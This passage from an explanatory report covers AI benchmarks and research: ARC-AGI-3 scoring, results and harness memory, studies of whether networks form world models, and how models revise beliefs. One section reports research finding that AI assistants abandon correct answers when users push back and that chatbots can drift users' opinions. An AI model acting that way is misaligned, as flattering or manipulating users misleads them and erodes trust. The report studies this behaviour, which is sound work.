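If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. A system that beats the baseline can score more than 100% on a level. The technical report caps the ratio of baseline actions to system actions at 1.15 before squaring it, which allows about 132%, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives a maximum of 115%.

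Later levels count for more. Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two, and never finishes the last. With weights of 1 to 5, its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 25% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) ÷ 15 = 31.7%

The score for a game also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, here 10 ÷ 15, or 66.7%. The final result is the average over all games.

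### How well people play

ARC Prize tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person had a 90-minute session and one attempt at each game, with no instructions. They earned about $130, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people usually tried each game, and it qualified for the benchmark if at least two of them finished it.

A score of 100% is hard for people to reach too, because the baseline for each level comes only from people who finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human attempts at the public games, and people solved the whole game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. OpenAI estimated from the same kind of records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

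The forum writer momom2 accuses ARC Prize of designing the metric to guarantee high human scores and punish anything lower. The criticism is partly fair, because "100%" sounds like an ordinary person's score. Squaring also exaggerates modest differences, since a player who needs 40% more actions than the baseline loses about half the marks. The action counts still allow a direct comparison between people and machines playing a game for the first time.

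### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a "provider adapter" that preserves the model's reasoning between actions. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels.

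*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarises further results that ARC Prize published on 4 December. The table below combines them with the earlier scores.

| Model | Date of model or first result | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
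| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize also lists a score of 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It does not name the harness, but the model was probably tested with the adapter, because the listed scores for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

Even GPT-6 Astra's lower score, 62.7% on the hidden games, is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester on the easier public games. With the adapter, the best models now learn these games in fewer actions than a typical person who succeeds.

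Smaller and cheaper models are far behind. Inkling 2 Small, a November 2026 model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. A model can therefore be good at inferring a rule from examples chosen for it but poor at finding out the rules by acting. However, some of the gap may come from the harness.

The best results were also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize spent less than $340 on each human tester for a whole session. In the standard harness, Astra cost less at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) than at medium effort ($48,090), because it finished the games in fewer actions when it reasoned more.

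### Is memory part of the ability?

OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July and published its explanation in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the record could hold only about 42 screens.

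OpenAI reran the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the private reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, replaces old material with a summary when the context fills up. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one-sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move. ARC Prize's provider adapter has the same two features. The standard harness in the September tests let a model select notes to carry forward.

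On one view, the standard harness puts models at a disadvantage because it removes their earlier reasoning after each action, while the human testers in San Francisco could remember their plans from one key press to the next. OpenAI also trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so removing it tests them under conditions that are rare in normal use.

The opposing view is that the adapter supplies part of the ability the test is meant to measure. A good learner has to decide what is worth remembering, and the standard harness tests this by leaving the model to keep its own notes. ARC Prize also told The Decoder, a technology news site, that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons between companies fair. The main evidence in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is a run of GPT-6 Astra in the adapter with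 reasoning effort set to "none". It scored 96.7%, 34 points more than the same model scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. That run had so little private reasoning to preserve that most of the benefit probably came from a better record of the game.

For a comparison with people, the first view is more convincing. The adapter contains no information about the games and uses only features available to ordinary users, unlike software written for particular games. Before the launch, ARC Prize tested a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game and left it at 0.0% on another. The technical report predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' own services, which is roughly what happened.

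The standard scores still show a weakness in the models, because a person who had to rely on a notebook could write notes good enough to carry on from. In the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, which suggests that some models write more useful notes than others. This difference isn't visible in the adapter scores, which are all close to 100%.

### Writing down the rules

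The most successful systems turn what they see into a short statement of the rules. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra described how each game worked as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. One such rule might be that the third key moves a block one cell to the right unless a wall is in the way. That is much shorter than a description of 4,096 cells, and it also predicts what will happen next. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. It translated games into algebraic notation, worked out equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

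Other developers built this practice into the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a system called Schema, in which the model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes the rules as a working program and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. If a prediction is wrong, the model revises the program. Once the predictions are correct, it plans its moves inside the program before making them in the game.

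GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the standard harness and 95.35% in Schema. When a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the overall score a little. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports 85.1% on the same games with the same model, for less than $20 a game, in another harness built around a program of the game's rules. Developers can study the public games while they design their systems, so these results don't show how well either harness would do on unfamiliar games.

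Results from the ARC Prize competition are better evidence on that point because the competition uses hidden games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with an open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, on a single graphics processor with no internet access. Its agents test each hypothesis about a game with a short batch of moves. They save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts in files, which remain available after the context fills up. Without a record of rejected hypotheses, an agent may use up actions testing them again. Frieder attributes the score to many choices in design and training, not to the files alone.

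*Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) found the same model less careful in another setup, where a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stated rules without testing them. The omission can go unnoticed because a player can finish a level with the wrong rule. Suppose a player wins by pushing a red square onto a target. The rule might concern red things or square things, and the player won't find out which until a later level has a red circle and a blue square. A test would show which rule is right earlier, but every exploratory action lowers the score for the current level, so testing is worthwhile only if what the player learns saves more actions later than the test uses.

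A full record of the game can serve a similar purpose. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in the competition for research papers with a system that records everything the model has seen and done and lets it search that history with code.

### Learning curves and brain scans

A final score does not show how learning progresses during a task. People's progress can be abrupt. In one of the public ARC-AGI-3 games, 2 of 11 players never got past the second level, but most of the others finished the whole game. Once they understood the basic rules, they had less trouble with the harder levels than with the start.

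*How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight people and a set of language models improved at word-based strategy games as they gained experience, which the models received in four different forms. The models improved, but more slowly and less steadily than the people. A sample of eight is too small to establish much about how fast people in general learn, and the models came out before the rapid gains of 2026. The result agrees with frontier models' poor scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 but may not hold for models such as GPT-6 Astra.

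Other research suggests that reasoning models can resemble people in how they learn a game as well as in how well they play it. *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, by Botos, Kumar and colleagues, used records of people who played unfamiliar games while a scanner measured their brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. It compared these people with three kinds of AI system. The first was a frontier reasoning model. The second learned by trial and error which actions lead to reward, without building a model of the game. The third used explicit theories of the game to plan, and updated the probability of each theory as evidence came in.

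The reasoning model's behaviour was the closest to people's while they were working out the games. Botos and colleagues also tested how well each system's internal activity could predict activity in brain regions that earlier research had linked to forming theories of a game. The reasoning model's predictions were about ten times as good as those of either of the two simpler systems. This shows that the model contains more of the relevant information than they do, but not that it uses the same method as the brain. A large model's internal activity contains a great deal of information, some of which may track what is on the screen or what a player is about to do.

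### How much data the learner needed beforehand

A model that learns a game in 50 actions has already learned from a vast amount of data. Children hear roughly 2 to 7 million words a year, so a 13-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is on the order of 100,000 times as much language as the child has heard.

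The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because the two learners end up with different knowledge. Llama 3's training text covered many languages, programming and far more facts than any teenager knows. The ratio is also based only on words, but children learn from what they see, touch and do as well, and they are born with brains that evolution has shaped.

The BabyLM Challenge removes part of the difference by having entrants train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a stricter category. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023) that the winning models in the first round did better on the organisers' language tests than models trained on trillions of words. The tests covered grammar and fairly simple language understanding, so the result shows that a network can learn much of a language's structure from about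 as many words as a child encounters. It does not show that such a network could go on to learn new games as GPT-6 Astra does.

Attempts to learn ARC puzzles from little data have had more limited success. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes training a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about 1,000 puzzles, including the worked examples of the test puzzles but not their answers. The network solved 44% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vahdati and colleagues report that a network with only 7 million adjustable weights had earlier reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. By December 2026, a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had scored 35.69% on the competition leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, above the previous year's winning score of 24% but far below the frontier models.

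Chollet's formula counts all relevant preparation against a learner, and preparation is the hardest part of the comparison to settle. Because ARC Prize keeps its games hidden, developers cannot train on the test itself, but they can still train a model on thousands of similar games, as may have happened with the earlier puzzles. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise from 0.50% to 100% came from better learning and how much came from practice on similar games. Many of the human testers had presumably played video games before too.

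## Does AI form an internal model of how the world works?

GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games well partly because it wrote down the rules of each one. Language models usually answer without writing out rules that people can read, so researchers have to work out what the network itself contains. Some argue that a network trained to predict the next word learns only statistical associations. Others think that very good prediction requires a model of whatever produced the text.

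The dispute involves three claims: that a network encodes facts about the state of the world, that it uses those facts to produce its output, and that the facts form one coherent model that supports new kinds of question. Each claim needs separate evidence, because a network can encode a fact without using it, and can use many facts that do not fit together. A good taxi driver, for example, keeps track of which junction the car has reached, chooses turns on that basis, and has one mental map of the city that still works when the police close a road.

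*MetaOthello* (2026) points out that "world model" also has two meanings. For researchers who study the insides of networks, it is a representation that can be used to reconstruct the current state, such as the pieces on a board. In reinforcement learning, it is something that predicts what will happen after a given action.

### Reading a board inside a network

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) looked for a world model in a network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs that may have changed several times.

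Othello-GPT is a small language model trained on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, each represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols. Nobody gave it the rules or told it which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

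As Othello-GPT reads a game, each of its layers produces 512 numbers, called activations. To test whether these activations encoded the board, the researchers trained small separate programs, called probes, to use them to estimate whether a particular square was empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, was wrong on at least 20% of squares. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, but on more than 25% when the researchers applied it to an untrained network.

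*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out a weakness in this evidence, which is that a nonlinear probe might be working out the board itself from a record of the moves. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely answered this objection. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white, and a linear probe could then read the board accurately. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked the linear probe and found it was 99% accurate. Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve because many discs never flip, so the recheck used the accuracy possible without working out any flips as a baseline. The linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

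Li and colleagues then tested whether the network used the encoded board to make its predictions. If it did, changing the board should change the predictions to match. They adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its calculation, repeating the edit in later layers because these otherwise restored the original disc. Judged against the edited board, the new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases, compared with 2.68 for the predictions from before the edit. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce.

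In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the layout of the board. There is strong evidence that networks encode and use the state of this small, closed world.

### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Coherence is harder to test, because a network can nearly always make a legal move without a good model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in over 99% of positions. A difference between two boards may not affect which moves are legal until hundreds of moves later.

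The researchers therefore tested longer sequences, using taxi trips in Manhattan on a street map with 4,580 intersections. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences that gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. A model trained on 2.9 million shortest routes seemed to do very well. It gave the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations in 91% of cases.

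If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward routes should be possible from there. On a test of whether models recognise this, where a perfect score is 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. A larger model trained on 91 million random routes scored 0.50.

The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the random-route model's directions. Their method added a false street only when no real street could explain a direction. The resulting map contained streets with impossible directions, such as one labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

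These faults mattered when the taxi had to take detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the researchers replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's routes were valid. That fell to 69% when each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, to 8% at a 10% chance, and to zero at 50%. The training routes averaged about 40 directions, so a 1% chance per turn would put at least one detour on about a third of trips. Roughly that share failed, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

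The random-route model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were detours, and 74% of the time when three-quarters were. Variety in the training routes probably mattered more than the model's size, since random routes pass through the unusual positions that detours create. A third model, just as large but trained on 31 million near-shortest routes, dropped to 52% when each turn had a 1% chance of being a detour, so size alone does not explain the result.

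The same pattern appeared in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the coherence tests and handled forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Othello-GPT's success therefore depends partly on random training games, and few real activities would supply data like that. Expert games, like efficient taxi routes, leave out most of the situations that would expose a faulty model. KataGo's errors with rings went unnoticed for the same reason.

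### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to many other problems:

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ ÷ *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton.

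Researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. Then they trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. For one group of solar systems, the best match made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance. The search found a different formula for each of five groups, and all five were wrong. When the researchers gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

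They concluded that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks. They found something similar when they trained Othello networks to output the board. The output boards often contained mistakes but still allowed the right set of legal moves, so the networks had recovered only as much of the board as their original task required.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The orbit study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. The network never fully learned which bins were close together, and without accurate distances it could not calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training so that small errors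 would not build up.

What their network learned then depended on how much of the past it could use. With 100 earlier positions, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly. The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

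A network that has only two positions needs the acceleration to make an accurate prediction, and acceleration is proportional to force. The researchers had in effect built in the assumption that two positions are enough. They also kept the sun's pull constant across all systems, so the network never had to learn how mass affects the force. Even so, the study weakens the claim that transformers cannot learn physical laws. The ellipse model was also coherent and gave better long-range predictions than the force model, so a network can have a good model of its task other than the one researchers are looking for.

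Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and had to fill in the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor, although the models' training text certainly included Newton's law. But the prompt did not label the values as forces, so the models may have learned the law and failed to recognise that it applied.

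### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, however the agent was built. Their proof did not require looking inside any network.

Let *P* be the probability that a given action in state *s* leads to state *s*′. A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, or a choice between several such series, and its depth *n* is the largest number of steps in any series. The agent may be imperfect. For every goal of depth up to *n*, it must succeed with at least (1 − *δ*) times the probability of the best possible agent, where *δ* is its failure rate. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate of *P* that satisfies

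|estimate − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

If *P* is 0.2, the failure rate is 0.2 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the true value. The estimate is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals or fails less often.

The proof works by giving the agent choices that reveal its model of the world. Suppose a gas burner lights on 30% of clicks, and a robot will click it ten times. Before it starts, the robot must choose a goal by pressing the left button to aim for at most *k* lights or the right button to aim for more than *k*. The chance of more than two lights is 62%, and the chance of more than three is 35%. The best possible robot picks the likelier goal, so it presses the right button when *k* is 0, 1 or 2 and switches to the left at 3. An observer who sees it switch at three out of ten can estimate the probability at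 30% without watching the burner. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch anywhere from 2 to 4, which gives an estimate between 20% and 40%. Repeating this for every state and action recovers the whole model.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model when the average failure rate was low.

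The theorem proves that an agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or stores it in any readable form. Very rare events can be missing from the model. Richens and colleagues also proved that agents pursuing only immediate results need no such model. The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed rules, in which the agent sees everything and can always get from any state to any other.

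*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of their surroundings. The goals it considers concern the true state of the world so, oddly, an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, an agent could be optimal without modelling the parts of the world it can't see.

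The theorem is consistent with the taxi study. The shortest-route model was good at one kind of goal but failed when a detour changed the task, so it did not meet the theorem's condition. The proof does not address whether any current language model meets it.

### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, borrowed a test from research on human reasoning. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. With a mechanical advantage of 4, a person needs only a quarter of the force. The advantage depends on how the ropes connect the parts, because some pulleys only change the rope's direction.

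Three versions of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus received 810 pulley diagrams as drawing code, without pictures. They gave the correct mechanical advantage 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and mostly ignored irrelevant details such as the height of the ceiling. Robertson and Wolff concluded that the models were roughly counting pulleys, a rule of thumb that works fairly often.

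In a further experiment, the models had to tell a working system from a jumble of the same parts. They did this well, with an F1 score of 0.8 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). When the alternative was a properly connected system that passed no force to the weight, the score fell to 0.46, about the level of guessing. The models could apparently represent where the parts were but not how force would travel through them. All four models date from 2024 or earlier and none was a reasoning model, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. Many people would also struggle to imagine a machine from the code that draws it.

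### Tests from 2026

More recent tests ask language models to write out a world model or keep one up to date. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five language models turned descriptions of games into formal models that a computer could run. Of 134 valid results, only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference version, and the usual error was adding structure that was not there. Some of these differences may be harmless, since a game can have several reasonable descriptions, but other differences are more basic. When the task was to model open-ended situations, 10 of Claude's 11 world models included chance, compared with only one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.

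*World Agent* (2026) had eight models maintain a simulated world, updating it as events unfolded. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking what caused what. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that in another test, ENACT, frontier models were near chance at reasoning forward through several physical steps, which people do very accurately.

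Long chains of predictions are difficult for any imperfect model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes the typical failure as compounding error, in which small mistakes build up until the predicted future is impossible. An agent can limit these errors by observing the actual result after each action. This may be one reason why GPT-6 Astra's written rules worked so well in ARC-AGI-3, where the game shows the result of every move.

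Video generators have a similar problem. Each frame can look realistic, yet a cup that passes behind a hand may never reappear. *The Trinity of Consistency as a Defining Principle for General World Models* (2026) argues that such a system counts as a world model only if its output stays consistent across space, time and different kinds of input. The paper proposes this standard but does not show that any video model meets it.

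Some developers prefer to build a world model into an AI system rather than hope that one emerges. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes systems with a separate component that predicts the results of possible actions, so that a robot can test a plan in simulation before carrying it out. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed designing AI around such a component.

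### The maps in people's heads

People use mental models. Studies summarised by Robertson and Wolff found that people work out how a pulley system moves by animating it in their minds, one part after another. In Oh's example, someone looking at a photograph of a diver in mid-air can infer that there is a pool below the edge of the picture, predict the splash, and say what would happen if the pool were empty.

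People's models of the world have gaps and contradictions too. Stevens and Coupe reported in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations* (1978) that people in San Diego tended to place Reno to the north-east, when it is to the north-west. They seemed to reason that Nevada is east of California, so a city in Nevada must be east of one in California. In a 1980 study by McCloskey, Caramazza and Green, many university students thought that a ball leaving a curved tube would continue along a curve, although it would go straight. In 2002, Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out an explanation.

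A person with a distorted map of a city can still drive around a closed road because street signs and landmarks correct the errors along the way, but the taxi models had no such cues. A closer human comparison is a driver reciting a whole route from memory while a passenger keeps changing the turns. Many experienced drivers would probably get lost doing this.

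## Does AI change its mind when evidence contradicts it?

Every world model has errors, so its usefulness depends partly on whether new observations correct them. Chatbots and agents, unlike the taxi models, receive corrections in the form of new facts, test results and news reports, and researchers have measured how they respond.

### How far should one observation move a belief?

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the standard answer. Suppose the cook in the borrowed kitchen is 90% sure that medium heat is safe on this stove. Then a pan scorches. The probability of that is 0.05 if the rule holds, since the cook may have looked away too long, and 0.9 if it does not. After the pan scorches, the probability that the rule holds is

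(0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.33

The cook should now think that the rule is probably false, but not certainly.

The same calculation is easier with odds. The cook began with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the rule. A scorched pan is 18 times as likely if the rule is false, so the odds become 9 to 18, or 1 to 2. If a second pan scorches independently, the odds become 1 to 36, which means the probability that the rule is true is less than 3%. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the order of independent observations should make no difference.

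An observation that is equally likely whether a belief is true or false should not change that belief. An AI can therefore revise its beliefs too much as well as too little, and a good test includes cases where it should keep the belief.

People often revise their beliefs too little. In an experiment by the psychologist Ward Edwards in the 1960s, one bag held 70% red chips and 30% blue, and another held the reverse. Someone chose a bag at random and drew 12 chips from it, putting each one back, and 8 were red. The probability that this was the mostly red bag is about 97%, but people typically said 70% to 80%.

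Language models usually revise their beliefs in the right direction. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports a test that gave models invented results on questions such as whether a drug increases a gene's activity. Every model's belief rose, on average, after supporting results and fell after refuting ones. But the size of the change varied widely between models that saw the same results, so they probably did not all weigh the evidence well.

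The order of the evidence can also matter when it should not. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models gave too little weight to weak evidence that contradicted stronger, earlier evidence. They departed from Bayes' rule even when prompted to follow it.

### Evidence or pressure?

A user's objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong, depending on how much more often the user objects to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose a chatbot is 90% sure of an answer and the user replies, "Are you sure?" If the user asks this equally often after right and wrong answers, the chatbot should stay 90% sure. If the user asks it after 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones, the chatbot's confidence should fall to about 82%. Repeating the question without a new reason should have little further effect.

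AI models often agree with users regardless of the evidence, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants frequently abandoned correct answers when a user challenged them. The paper traced part of the problem to training on human ratings, because raters sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

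Chatbots can also put pressure on users, gradually talking them into new opinions. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) separated such drift from changes of mind caused by new evidence, testing seven models on 2,400 series of conversations about health, politics, personal values and products. Models that adapted strongly to each user were poor at resisting drift, while those that kept closer to the facts often missed when a user had changed their mind for a good reason. The models named in the paper, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024, so current models may balance the two differently.

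People give in to pressure too. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines was the same length as another line after several actors had confidently given the same wrong answer. About a third of the participants' answers matched the actors' wrong answer, although the correct one was obvious.

### Learning the rules of a small world

Evidence is harder to use when nobody points it out. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, a set of 43 small worlds on coloured grids. Some resemble old arcade games, and others simulate processes such as plant growth. In 17 of the 43, the same action can have different results by chance. The player can press arrow keys, click on cells, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. They first explore for as long as they want, with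 no goal or reward, and then take a test.

Each world has three tests, for 129 tasks in all. In the prediction test, part of the grid becomes hidden while a sequence plays, and the player chooses which of six pictures shows the hidden part at the end. In the change-detection test, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the player has to find when it changed. In the planning test, the player has to arrange part of the grid into a given pattern without resetting.

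Change detection resembles the task in the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and the examiner changes the correct rule without warning. Healthy adults usually switch after a few mistakes. Brenda Milner reported in 1963 that patients with damage to certain parts of the frontal lobes tended to keep sorting by the old rule, which psychologists call perseveration.

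Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models from 2025, and later added Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026.

| Player | Overall | Prediction | Change detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80th percentile on each task) | 90.2% | – | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% |
| o3 | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% |
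| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% |

Guessing would score about 17% on the prediction test. In the planning test, a program that acted at random reached the goal 39.9% of the time, more often than any of the 2025 models, although it had up to 1,000 steps.

The human score of 90.2% is higher than the average participant's score, possibly much higher. Twenty people tried each task, and the researchers used the score at the 80th percentile to reduce the effect of participants who made little effort. On a task with no partial credit, this makes the human score 100% even if only five of the twenty people solved it. Each model had only one attempt at each task.

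People and models also explored differently. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% for every 2025 model. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done with small variations, which is a good way to find out what a single change does. The models repeated far less. Warrier and colleagues suggest that people were using resets to test hypotheses, but note that their study doesn't prove resets caused the better scores.

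The models made some of their errors because they never saw the relevant evidence. While exploring, people triggered 92.5% of the conditional rules in the worlds' programs, compared with 69% to 83% for the 2025 models. In four of the five models, scores tended to be higher when the model had seen more of the rules in action. But even the models that had seen most of the rules usually failed the tests, so missing evidence can't fully explain the errors.

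Another explanation is that the models did not revise their beliefs. Warrier and colleagues found cases where a model wrote in its notes that the test contradicted a rule it had inferred earlier, but still used that rule to make its prediction. They don't say how many cases they found. In the example they print, Claude 4 Sonnet had concluded that the arrow keys moved a blue cell along a single row. During the test, the cell left the row without a key press, and the model noted that this was "Different from exploration phase". It then proposed one regular pattern after another to explain the movement. This was one of the worlds that involve chance, but the model never wrote in its notes that the cell might be moving at random.

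Low scores have other causes too. A program with access to the true rules of every world also did worse than the human figure on all three tests, because it could search only ten moves ahead when planning.

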